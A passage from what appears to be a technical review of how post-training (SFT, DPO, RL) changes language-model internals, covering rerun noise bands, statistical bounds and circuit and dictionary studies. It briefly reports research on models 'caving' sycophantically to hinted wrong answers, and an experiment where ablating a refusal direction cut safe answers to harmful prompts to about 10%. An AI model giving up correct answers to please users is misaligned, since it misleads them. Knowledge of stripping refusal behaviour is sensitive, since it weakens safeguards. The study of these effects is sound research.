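| SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
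| DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

The rerun band is the range of distances between reruns. SFT moved the graph well beyond it, and Chen and colleagues replicated this in a preregistered test on Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model from another family with a different kind of SAE. They later raised the number of SFT reruns on Qwen from 4 to 20, and all 20 lay outside the band. SFT that trained all the weights also moved the graph farther from the base (0.308–0.319) than its reruns were from each other (0.095–0.126), so the result does not depend on the small adapters.

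DPO's displacement stays at the edge of its band regardless of the number of steps. The average hardly grew between 12 and 60 steps (from 0.0327 to 0.0342), and the number of runs outside the band went from three to one and back to three. Chen and colleagues claim neither a detection nor a non-detection.

The metric may have a floor at about this level. When they built the base model's graph on two types of GPU, the two versions were 0.0367 apart, as far as the most displaced DPO run was from the base. They suspect that small numerical differences reorder the pairs close to the 10,000 cutoff. If so, almost any change to the weights might displace the graph by about 0.03, and the distances in the DPO rows could be mostly this effect. Building every graph on one type of GPU, as they did for the table, makes the comparison fair but does not remove this sensitivity.

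The SFT result does not depend on the cutoff. It also held in a direct comparison of the layer-22 activations, with no SAE and no list of pairs. On each of five metrics, all 20 SFT runs were outside their band, while the number of 29-step DPO runs outside theirs ranged from zero to three of four, depending on the metric.

GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, and here it updated all the weights. The model learned the task, since its accuracy on 100 held-out problems rose from 53% to about 89%. Yet all five runs stayed within their band. A change may still have occurred without being detected. The band is probably too wide because it mixes runs of different lengths and one with a different reward, and comparing runs with each other cannot rule out a small change that all of them share.

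Chen and colleagues caution against concluding that RL changes behaviour without changing structure, because they measured accuracy on function-calling prompts but displacement on general text. When they measured displacement on function-calling prompts too, the spread between the GRPO-family runs was about 25 times as large, and even SFT did not stand out against it. A developer should therefore check that a probe set can reveal a change already known to be large before treating a flat line on it as a sign that nothing has regressed.

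They also measured the public Tülu 3 checkpoints, which come from a full-scale post-training pipeline for Llama-3.1-8B. The displacement was 0.331 from base to SFT and 0.204 from SFT to DPO. Two different RL stages then added 0.042 and 0.094. DPO appears to have a much larger effect here than in the small experiment, but it also trained all the weights and used about 271,000 preference pairs instead of 398. With one public checkpoint per stage, there is no rerun band for comparison. The closest substitute is the distance of 0.097 between the two RL models, which differ in their methods as well as their seeds.

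### Four misreadings

The top 1% of active layer-22 features received 42.9% of the total weight in the GRPO model's graph and 42.7% in the base model's, so the concentration was almost all present before reinforcement learning. Without the base figure, it might have been mistaken for an effect of training, because shuffling the weights of the base graph gives only about 33%. Chen and colleagues call this comparison a matched-base control. Only the change in a metric from the base model is attributed to training, and both models are measured with the same SAE and the same texts.

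Sparsity can also be misread. Researchers often report it as the average number of active dictionary entries per token, and a fall can suggest that training has narrowed what the model uses. For Qwen, the average was exactly 50.0 at every checkpoint because a top-k SAE fixes the number, but a developer could easily mistake this for stability in the model. In Gemma-2-2B, whose SAE doesn't fix the number, the average rose from 184.8 to 198.6 between the base and the chat model.

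They also corrected an apparent scaling law in their own earlier draft, which had concentration rising from 51.1% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 84.0% in an 8-billion one. The first figure actually came from a 70-million-parameter Pythia. The second used the top 1% of all dictionary entries instead of the top 1% of active ones. Because the larger model's dictionary is twice as wide, its top 1% contains twice as many entries and so holds more of the weight. Measured by the share held by the top 1% of active entries, concentration fell from 42.7% to 35.2%.

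In an earlier version of the study, 0 of 4 DPO runs were outside the band at 12 steps, 2 of 4 at 29 and 4 of 4 at 60, which looked like an effect that grew with training. But the base graph had been built on one type of GPU and the run graphs on others. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt them all on the same type, the counts became 3, 1 and 3 of 4, and they withdrew the claim.

### What a few reruns can certify

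The first SFT run was 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average distance between reruns. That standard deviation comes from only six distances between four runs, and the distances are not independent because each run contributes to three of them, so the result is weaker evidence against coincidence than it would ordinarily be.

Chen and colleagues prove how much the comparison can establish without assumptions about how the noise is distributed. They start from the hypothesis that training changes the graph no more than a rerun does, so the base and the *k* reruns are *k* + 1 interchangeable checkpoints. Finding that the base is further from every run than any two runs are from each other would count against this hypothesis.

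Only one checkpoint can be the odd one out. Suppose that A and B both were, and take any third checkpoint C. Since A is the odd one out, A must be further from C than B is. Since B is too, B must be further from C than A is, which is a contradiction. As the checkpoints are interchangeable, each has the same chance of being the odd one, so for the base

p ≤ 1 / (k + 1)

With four reruns, the strongest possible result is p ≤ 1/5, however far SFT moved the graph. Reaching the usual 5% threshold takes 19 reruns, all outside the band. The 20 reruns give p ≤ 1/21, or 4.8%. If a developer looks at only one of the *k* runs and finds it outside the band, the bound is weaker, at 1/*k*.

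The same reasoning gives stronger evidence when it compares two recipes. After 29 steps, the four SFT runs were 0.0571–0.0615 from the base and the four DPO runs were 0.0317–0.0356 from it, so every SFT run had moved further than every DPO run. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight runs "SFT", and only two separate the groups completely, one with all the SFT runs above the DPO runs and one with them all below. If the label made no difference, the probability of complete separation would therefore be at most 2/70 (2.9%). Chen and colleagues computed this after seeing the result, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

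With three runs per recipe, the equivalent bound is 2/20, or 10%. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) retrained two versions of a model with three seeds each and found complete separation on all four metrics, which gives a p-value of 10%. A *t*-test on the same runs gave p-values between 0.003 and 0.008. The *t*-test can go below 10% because it assumes the noise follows a bell curve, but three runs are too few to check this.

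The base is also not really interchangeable with the runs, because every run starts from it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and rest their claim about SFT mainly on the size of the effect, the replication in Llama and the clear gap from DPO. That seems right to me, since a bound of 1/5 would not be convincing on its own.

### A displaced graph is not a changed mechanism

Equal numbers of steps do not mean equal training pressure here, because the DPO runs used a tenth of the SFT learning rate, fewer examples and no dropout. Steps multiplied by learning rate is a crude measure of that pressure, and by this measure even the 60-step DPO runs had about a fifth as much as the SFT runs. The comparison is therefore between two typical recipes and cannot show that the DPO objective itself is gentler.

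The SFT data was also narrow, consisting only of 900 function-calling examples. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which narrow fine-tuning left traces in a model's activations even on unrelated text, and mixing in pretraining data largely removed those traces. The displacement they found may be such a trace, and a broad SFT dataset might produce a different displacement.

A larger issue for interpretability is that displacement doesn't distinguish improvement from regression. It shows that different features are active together, but the new graph could be easier to read than the old one. The measurement doesn't even need readable features, since SFT stood out from the GRPO runs about as clearly when random directions replaced the trained SAE.

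They then tested whether the displaced features had taken on a new role. They took the layer-14 features whose pairs appeared only in the SFT graph, replaced their contributions with those from another prompt, and measured how much the model's output changed on 4,816 new texts. With graphs of 10,000 pairs, replacing these features changed the output 12 times as much as replacing random features on average, but only 3.5 times as much by the median.

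If SFT had given the features found only in the SFT graph a new role, they should matter more in the SFT model than in the base model, relative to the features found only in the base graph. With graphs of 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, the difference went slightly the other way. With 2,000 pairs, the features from the base graph did not beat the random ones, so that comparison was unusable. The result was "mixed" under the rules set in advance, and Chen and colleagues stopped describing the change as rewiring.

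Of 138 pairs that were present in the base model and all the GRPO runs but missing after SFT, 86 led to a single layer-22 feature that responds to digits, whitespace and markup. Removing the contributions of the main layer-14 features in these pairs raised that feature's activity by 4.9% in the base model and 5.7% in the SFT model. The causal link was therefore no weaker after SFT, even though the pairs had dropped out of the graph. This would look like lost structure on a displacement chart, so a developer should test a large displacement with an intervention before calling it a regression.

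### False alarms and an alarm rule

A developer who tracks four metrics at 24 checkpoints makes 96 comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the developer can expect about five false alarms even when nothing is wrong (96 × 0.05 = 4.8). If the comparisons were independent, the chance of having none would be under 1%.

Four reruns are too few for a 5% threshold. The bound for each comparison is 1/5, so there could be as many as 19 false flags across the 96 comparisons. A stricter threshold does not help, because dividing 5% by 96 gives about 0.05%, and certifying a result at that level would take 1,919 reruns.

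Requiring two flags in a row filters out one-off measurement errors. But neighbouring checkpoints come from the same runs, so a chance result at one is likely to persist at the next, and false flags can occur in long streaks that look like a trend.

It makes more sense to treat a flag as a lead and confirm it with new runs:

1. Flag a metric if it worsens in every rerun by more than the reruns differ from each other, at two consecutive checkpoints, and by enough to matter in practice (say, five points of sufficiency).
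2. Train four new runs of the stage and four control runs, which continue from the same base on ordinary text with the same number of steps and the same learning rate.
3. Measure only the flagged metrics, at the flagged checkpoints, on new probe texts.
4. Raise an alarm if all four new runs score worse than all four controls.

Because the direction is fixed in advance, only one of the 70 possible labellings counts, so each false flag has at most a 1/70 chance of passing. Five false flags would produce 0.07 false alarms on average, or one in about 14 such charts, and 19 would produce 0.27. The control runs also avoid the problem that the base is not interchangeable with the runs, and they separate the effect of SFT from the effect of any further training. The test requires eight extra runs, but only when a metric has been flagged, and the same eight can serve every flagged metric.

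A developer who already has 19 runs of an established recipe can test one run of a new version on all 96 comparisons at once. For each of the 20 runs, they measure every comparison relative to the other 19 runs and take the worst result. If the new run's worst result is the worst of the 20, the probability of that happening by chance is at most 1/20 for the whole chart, however closely the metrics are related.

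### When reruns are too expensive

Few developers can afford to pretrain a large model several times to measure noise. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the variation between the last few checkpoints of a single run could be used to estimate it instead. The researchers trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that fluctuated more from checkpoint to checkpoint also varied more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order (1 would be a perfect fit).

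However, the two spreads can be correlated without being equal, and this correlation was measured on benchmark scores, not interpretability metrics. A developer could measure both spreads on a small model and apply their ratio to the large one. If a metric varies three times as much between small runs as between late checkpoints of one run, the developer would multiply the large model's checkpoint spread by three to estimate its spread between runs. This assumes that the ratio stays the same for the larger model, which nobody seems to have tested for interpretability metrics. If the metric is still rising or falling, the developer also has to subtract the trend before calculating the checkpoint spread.

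For small models, public reruns make it possible to estimate the noise between seeds without training new models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released nine new pretraining runs for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. With the original run, that makes ten per size, each with Pythia's full set of checkpoints. Accuracy was generally consistent between seeds, but two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers, both with sudden loss spikes. A noise band built from three runs could easily miss such outliers, or include one and become far too wide.

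Models with similar accuracy also gave different answers to individual questions. Agreement between the final models was only moderate, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A narrow band for an average score therefore does not imply a narrow band for the model's behaviour on a particular input, and each interpretability metric needs its own band.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) applied its measures of attention heads to nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter model at every checkpoint. In the same model, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads attending to the previous token emerged at roughly similar checkpoints in every seed. The timing of a change may therefore carry over between runs better than its exact size, though results from a model this small are weak evidence about large models.

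If a suspicious change appears late in pretraining, a developer can return to the last checkpoint before it and repeat only that stretch two or three times, with the data in a different order each time. If the change recurs every time, the order of the data did not cause it. The repeats share the same earlier training, so they will probably vary less than full reruns would. A change only slightly larger than the variation among them could therefore still be specific to that pretraining run.

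## What supervised fine-tuning changes

In Chen and colleagues' reruns, SFT changed which features are active together more than a new seed did. The reruns do not show whether SFT makes the model harder to understand. Some researchers argue that SFT mostly uses existing parts of the model in new ways, so an explanation of the base model should need only modest corrections. Others report that SFT substantially changes a model's features even where the raw activations look almost unchanged. The two sides disagree partly because they measured different things.

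### The base model's circuit in fine-tuned models

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested whether a circuit found in Llama-7B, a 2023 model, also works in models fine-tuned from it. In the task, the model reads which box each of seven objects is in ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q") and then completes "Box F contains the". The team found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that matched the full model's accuracy with every other head's output replaced by its average and the MLPs left intact. They then ran the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned models. Vicuna was fine-tuned on user conversations. Goat and FLoat were both fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat with LoRA and FLoat by updating all its weights.

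| Model | Full model's accuracy | 72 heads alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Sufficiency fell by 11 points in Goat, but the original circuit alone still performed better there than the full Llama-7B model. From Llama-7B to Goat, the full model gained 16 points and the circuit gained 7, so the rest of the gain depends on other heads. When Prakash and colleagues searched again in Goat and FLoat, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72, so the old explanation still holds but is incomplete.

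The heads also kept their roles. In all the models, they tracked the position of the queried box in the text and passed it to later heads, which used it to fetch the object. Copying the activations of circuit components from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B improved Llama-7B's performance. This is good evidence that fine-tuning strengthened the same mechanism, because the copied activations would probably not help a model that worked differently.

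This is the clearest case of reuse, but the task made reuse more likely. Llama-7B could already do the task fairly well, and the arithmetic data did not train the model on it directly. Vicuna, the closest of the three to ordinary chat SFT, hardly improved, so new heads could have contributed little.

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of maths problem that it was bad at, including addition and least common multiples. They used EAP-IG to find a new circuit before fine-tuning and at ten checkpoints during it, keeping 5% of the connections each time. Sufficiency was above 80% except for addition and subtraction before fine-tuning, where it was 77.5%. The circuits' connections changed two to three times as much as their components, and both changed less as training went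 on. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reorganises circuits rather than just adding a few components.

The sufficiency scores suggest that a small circuit can still explain the model after SFT. They do not show whether the original circuit still works, which would require testing that circuit in the fine-tuned model. The evidence that SFT reorganises circuits is weaker. A component stays in a circuit as long as any of its connections does, so a head could lose 19 of its 20 connections and still count as unchanged. Connections would therefore tend to change more than components even if the search picked at random among equivalent connections. Rai and colleagues' searches also returned different connections for two halves of one dataset. The comparison with the base model is also hard to interpret, because when the base model mostly fails a task, its circuit for that task reproduces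 the wrong answers.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found more signs that SFT adds heads to circuits. It fine-tuned a small Qwen model on written-out solutions to maths problems and built a circuit every 100 steps. Many heads joined the circuit and most of them stayed until the end, with a similar pattern in a Llama model. Disabling about ten of the new heads reduced performance on every benchmark, often to near zero. The tuned model evidently depended on these heads, though they already existed in the base model, since SFT did not change the architecture. Showing that SFT made them necessary would also require evidence that the base model can do without them.

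### Heads that were there before SFT

A circuit can seem to appear during SFT because the researcher tests it in a format that the base model cannot handle. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied prompts that contain a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is B". Models often abandon a correct answer when given such a hint, which the paper calls caving. In three models, resetting eight heads to their values without the hint reversed 69–92% of the changed answers across four kinds of hint. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

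In chat format, post-training seemed to increase caving (abandoning a correct answer under pressure) in four of six models. But four of the six base models rarely answered correctly in that format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, which both the base and post-trained versions can process, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four models that had shown it.

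Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned the base Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint. In chat format, the fine-tuned model caved to hints at least as often as a model trained on a full SFT mixture of 939,000 examples. Resetting eight attention heads, which they had already identified in Meta's own chat version of the model, undid 54–73% of the changed answers. Without any training, placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the base model's caving rate from 22% to 69%, measured on questions where a post-trained model caves.

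SFT mostly changed when the model used this circuit, although a developer who measured it only in chat format would see it appear to form during SFT. Copying the base model's query and output weights for these heads back into the post-trained model barely affected caving, so the difference probably lies in the input the heads receive from other parts of the model. The tuned models were an imperfect match for the full SFT model, answering 48–54% of prompts without a hint correctly, compared with 73%. The eight heads also played only a modest role in sycophancy outside multiple-choice questions.

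### Chopra's evidence that features drift

Most of the evidence against simple reuse comes from features. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compared Gemma 3 1B before and after SFT on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school maths (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. Each task's training run started from a fresh copy of the model and updated all its weights, using 2,000 examples, or 50 for tool calling.

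He measured the change in two ways at layers 7, 13 and 22 of the model's 26. One was the cosine similarity between the raw activations before and after SFT. The other was the similarity between the outputs of a frozen dictionary, meaning the lists of how strongly each entry fires. These are the results at the end of training for the largest dictionary, which has 262,144 entries:

| Task | Raw, layer 7 | Raw, layer 13 | Raw, layer 22 | Dictionary, layer 7 | Dictionary, layer 13 | Dictionary, layer 22 |
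|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

The paper's introduction gives 0.509 instead of 0.557 for MultiNLI, possibly because that figure comes from a smaller dictionary. The late layer changed most on every task. Much of the change came early in training. On WildJailbreak, the layer-22 score dropped to 0.762 after the first 400 examples, and the other 1,600 lowered it by only another 0.055.

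Chopra concludes that the stability of the raw activations hides substantial drift in what the model represents. But the "base" model was Gemma 3 1B IT, which had already been instruction-tuned, so the results concern narrow fine-tuning of a chat model, not the first SFT of a pretrained model. Each test set had only 100 examples, or 13 for tool calling, and came from the same task as the training data, where the largest change would be expected. Each task had only one run, so the size of the drift between two seeds is unknown.

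The paper also reports that safety training is unusual in affecting early layers more than late ones. To find the affected features, Chopra identified the main directions in which the activations had moved, nudged the original activations along each one, and counted how often each dictionary feature switched on or off. For WildJailbreak, he lists 30 switched features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. However, the method keeps only the ten most frequently switched features for each direction it flags as unusual, so these totals reflect three flagged directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, not how many features switched. The percentages are also based on these capped lists. The paper points out that 40% of the switched features at layer 22 were about code after training on MultiNLI, which has nothing to do with code, but that is four features out of ten.

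### How a threshold magnifies a small shift

Gemma's dictionaries use a threshold called JumpReLU. Each entry computes a reading from the activations and outputs it if it is above the entry's threshold, or outputs zero otherwise. Suppose a dose entry has a threshold of 10 and reads 10.3 on a sentence about a prescription. If SFT lowers the reading by 5%, to 9.8, the output falls from 10.3 to 0, even though the model's representation has barely changed.

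A few such cases can dominate the similarity score. In this invented example, every entry has a threshold of 10:

| Entry | Reading before | Reading after | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| B | 10.3 | 9.8 | 10.3 | 0 |
| C | 10.2 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 0 |
| D | 9.8 | 10.2 | 0 | 10.2 |
| E | 9.7 | 10.2 | 0 | 10.2 |

No reading changes by much more than 5%, and the two lists of readings have a cosine similarity of 0.999, but the similarity of the outputs is only 0.66. In principle, the threshold alone could therefore produce a fall almost as large as the one Chopra found for MultiNLI. How much of his result it explains depends on how many entries are close to their thresholds, which the study does not report.

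The raw similarities also make the change look smaller than it is. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.960 differ by a vector 28% as long as either of them:

√(2 − 2 × 0.960) = 0.28

Activations can also share a large component that is the same for every text. If this component made up 90% of the squared length, two activations with nothing else in common would still have a similarity of 0.90. A similarity of 0.96 would then mean that the remaining parts had a similarity of only 0.6, because 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. The dictionary subtracts a fixed vector before it computes the readings, which may remove much of the shared component. So the gap between 0.960 and 0.557 could arise even if fine-tuning did not selectively rewrite features.

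A simple control would be to add random shifts of the same size to the original model's activations and run them through the dictionary. If the similarity also fell to about 0.56, the score would not show that SFT had targeted particular features, but it would if the similarity stayed at 0.85. Comparing the readings before the threshold is applied would help too. Chopra does neither, although he reports that the similarity fell with all three dictionary sizes.

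*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) shows that the number of active entries in a frozen dictionary can easily change without further training of the model. Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero. Pruning the smallest half of Gemma 3 1B's weights reduced the average number of active entries per token from 11.4 to 4.5, while the share of variance that the dictionary failed to reconstruct rose only from 1.1% to 7.7%. A different method that also pruned half the weights left 11.0 entries active. Pruning can damage a model, so some features may have disappeared, but a developer who looked only at the reconstruction would have missed most of the difference.

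An average similarity also doesn't show how widely the change is spread. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a maths dataset and found that the shift at layer 25 was mostly confined to a small subset of dictionary entries. A few strong entries could therefore lower the similarity score considerably while most entries stay the same. This model had also been instruction-tuned beforehand.

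### Dictionaries that transfer to chat models

Chopra cites earlier work by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, as evidence that dictionaries are fragile under fine-tuning. Its main finding was closer to the opposite. They trained a dictionary with about 131,000 entries on a middle layer of Mistral-7B and applied it to the chat version of the model. A few tokens, under 1% of the total, have extremely large activations, mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. The dictionary reconstructs these very badly, so the table gives results with and without them:

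| Dictionary applied to the chat model | Loss recovered | Added loss | Variance explained | Active entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the chat model, outliers removed | 99.01% | 0.08 | 69.2% | 101 |
| Trained on the base model, outliers removed | 98.85% | 0.10 | 60.9% | 126 |
| Trained on the base model, outliers kept | 98.38% | 0.14 | 32.2% | 170 |
| Base dictionary after refitting, outliers kept | 98.75% | 0.11 | 65.4% | 86 |

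The base dictionary scores almost as well on loss recovered as one made for the chat model. But this score is measured against the loss from zeroing the layer, which is so high (10.37) that the score could hardly fall much. With the outliers removed, the base dictionary explains 8 percentage points less of the variance and needs about a quarter more entries. The original was trained on 800 million tokens, and refitting it on 5 million removed most of this difference. This suggests the base dictionary needed only a small update, though Kissane and colleagues did not check whether the refitted entries were as easy to understand.

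The reverse transfer went worse. The chat dictionary explained 52.6% of the variance on the base model, compared with 68.1% for the base model's own dictionary. Chat tuning may have removed some structure, in which case the chat dictionary would lack entries for it. A difference in the scale of the two models' activations could also explain the gap. Weaker activations would leave more entries inactive, and only 72 fired instead of 101. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

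Transfer also failed in one of the three model families Kissane and colleagues tried, Gemma v1 2B, where chat tuning had changed the weights unusually much. They looked only at middle layers and warn that results may differ elsewhere. Later work supports this warning. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked positions instead of always writing from left to right. Dictionaries trained on the base model worked well in the instruction-tuned version at five of six layers, but not at the deepest. Chopra also found the largest change in the latest layer he examined, so layer depth may partly explain why his results appear to contradict those of Kissane and colleagues.

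In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on six pairs of base and chat models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, at three depths. Switching from ordinary text to chat text worsened the reconstruction by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. Most of the loss therefore came from the change in text, but a developer who changed the text and the model together would have attributed all of it to SFT.

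Galichin and colleagues then compared which entries fired in the two models, using the 13–17% of tokens on which the models' activations differed most. Overlap was between 0.1 and 0.5. Their dictionary lets 100 entries fire on each token, so roughly 18 to 67 of them were the same in both models. Yet the reconstruction error was clearly smaller than the distance between the two models' activations, so the base dictionary captured some of what was new in the chat model. They infer that fine-tuning makes existing features fire in new situations. Their top-k dictionary also has a cutoff, and they do not report how much overlap a random shift would leave.

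Their experiment on refusal is more convincing because it includes an intervention. Earlier work had found a direction in the activations that largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. In Gemma-2-2B, they used a dictionary trained on the base model and chose 64 entries that responded more to harmful than to harmless prompts in the chat model, then chose 64 the same way in the base model. Only five were in both lists. When they approximated the refusal direction with the chat model's 64 entries and removed that approximation, the share of safe answers to harmful prompts fell from about 100% to 10%. With the base model's entries, it fell only to about 70%. Dictionary entries had therefore taken on a role in refusal that they apparently did not have in the base model.

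This is good evidence of reuse, but a base dictionary could not have revealed new features. The 64 entries captured only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length, and the rest may be new structure or many weaker old features. The prompts also had chat formatting in one model and plain formatting in the other, which could explain some of the difference between the two lists. Chat models have often gone through preference training or RL as well, so none of these transfer results isolates the effect of SFT.

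Good reconstruction does not show that features kept their meaning. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries trained with one part fixed at random values matched fully trained dictionaries on next-token loss, although they explained 12–13% less of the variance. Chopra's low similarities are therefore compatible with the high loss recovered in Kissane and colleagues' work. If two dictionary entries point in almost the same direction, replacing one with the other changes the feature activations a great deal but the reconstruction very little.

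### SFT compared with reinforcement learning

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared SFT and RL on science questions, starting from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which again was already a chat model. They searched for a circuit of attention heads in each model and counted how many heads from the original model's circuit were still in the trained model's circuit. After two passes through the training data, 59.0% remained with SFT and 72.5% with RL. They conclude that RL preserves circuits better, which could explain why it causes less forgetting of earlier abilities.

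The paper is unclear about where the RL run started. Its method section describes training the SFT model first and then refining it with RL, but its results section describes both SFT and RL as starting with the original circuit fully intact. If RL started from the SFT model, it must have repaired the circuit by restoring heads that SFT had removed, and the paper compares SFT with SFT followed by RL. If both started from the original model, the paper makes the comparison its conclusion needs, and the same number instead supports the claim that RL preserves the circuit.

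The retention scores are also less impressive when compared with chance. The original circuit contains 297 of the model's 576 attention heads, and the SFT and RL circuits contain about 265 and 296. Random sets of those sizes would include 46% and 51% of the original circuit, respectively. Elsewhere, Rojas Nunez and colleagues give retention as 52% for SFT and 68% for RL, which would put SFT only 6 points above chance. Without repeated searches on the same model, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining difference comes from training. The study also covers only one model and one task, and a circuit containing half the model's heads does not simplify the model much.

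Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, have a cleaner design. They trained separate SFT and RL models from the same base on the same dataset, once with Qwen3-4B-Base and once with Qwen2.5-7B. They fitted a crosscoder to the base model and each tuned one, and compared the lengths of each feature's directions:

relative length = length in tuned model / (length in base model + length in tuned model)

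A feature with lengths of 0.9 and 1.1 scores 0.55, so the models share it. A score near 1 means the feature belongs almost entirely to the tuned model. After both kinds of training, most features scored close to 0.5. SFT quickly introduced many specialised features, which then stabilised. RL made smaller changes that continued throughout training.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports that a crosscoder's sparsity penalty can shrink a feature's direction to almost nothing in a model that uses the feature only weakly. A feature that SFT merely strengthened could therefore look new. This bias affects both the SFT and RL comparisons, so the finding that SFT changes more than RL is more reliable than any count of new features.

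SFT and RL also used different training signals, although the dataset was the same. RL typically scores only the outcome, whereas SFT imitated complete solutions from a stronger model. Some of the specialised SFT features may therefore represent that model's style. For RL, Shi and colleagues identified a small set of features whose removal made the tuned model worse and whose amplification made the base model better. This is consistent with RL strengthening features the base model already has.

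### Moved, added or lost

Most of these designs could detect a change without being able to identify its kind:

| Design | Studies | Explanations it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| New circuit search in each model | Wang and colleagues; Rojas Nunez and colleagues | The task moved to other parts, or the search returned an equivalent circuit |
| Frozen dictionary, comparing which entries fire | Chopra | Features shifted slightly, moved to other entries or disappeared |
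| Frozen dictionary, comparing reconstruction | Kissane and colleagues; *DLM-Scope* | Features kept their meaning, or the information spread over more entries |
| Crosscoder with a sparsity penalty | Shi and colleagues | SFT created a feature, or strengthened a weak one |

The best-supported view is that SFT reuses existing heads and adds others. Prakash and colleagues tested the old circuit and also ran a new search, so they could show that the original heads still worked and that additional heads now contributed. Gupta and colleagues intervened on the same heads in models before and after tuning, and found that a small amount of SFT can make a model use them in a new format. An explanation of the base model is therefore still useful after SFT, but incomplete.

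Changes in a circuit's connections and in which dictionary entries fire suggest that fine-tuning altered the model's internal structure. This evidence is limited because most of the studies did not repeat their searches or apply random shifts to measure how much change to expect from the method alone. The refusal experiment is the main exception, but some of the difference in that experiment may come from the prompt format.

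None of the studies shows that SFT destroyed readable structure, but they were poorly suited to detecting such damage. The circuit studies mostly examined tasks that the models still did well or had learned to do better, and lost structure is more likely to show up where performance has fallen. The dictionary studies averaged over many texts, which can hide the loss of a rare feature.

Shi and colleagues' models would be a good place to test whether SFT removes the structure behind an ability or leaves it in place but unused. After SFT on reasoning data, Qwen2.5-7B's score on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, fell from 77.6 to 30.1, where guessing would score about 20. After RL, it was 76.1. A developer could find the base model's circuit for these questions and test it in the SFT model, then briefly fine-tune the SFT model on a few hundred generic examples that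 include no commonsense questions. If the score recovered, the structure had probably survived and the model had stopped using it. If the score stayed low, and the old circuit, a new circuit search and probes at every layer all failed too, that would be real evidence that the structure was lost.

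## What preference optimisation changes

SFT only makes good answers more probable, whereas DPO makes them more probable relative to bad ones. DPO may therefore change a model's internals differently than more SFT would.

### The objective, the reference model and β

For one prompt, the DPO loss is

loss = −log σ(β × margin)

margin = [log π(preferred) − log π_ref(preferred)] − [log π(rejected) − log π_ref(rejected)]

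Here π(preferred) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the whole preferred answer. π_ref(preferred) is the probability that the reference model, a frozen copy of the checkpoint at which DPO started, gives to the same answer. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses.

At the first step the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3. The margin is now 5, and the loss is 0.47 if β is 0.1, or 0.08 if β is 0.5. The gradient of the pair's loss with respect to the margin has size β × σ(−β × margin). With β at 0.5, this has dropped from 0.25 to 0.04, so the pair has already had most of its effect, whereas with β at 0.1 it has only dropped from 0.05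 to 0.04, and the pair will keep widening the margin for much longer.

A large β therefore keeps the fully trained model closer to the reference. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the ideal end point for training of this type:

final probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

If one answer's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, its odds over the other grow 7.4-fold when β is 0.1 but only 1.5-fold when β is 0.5.

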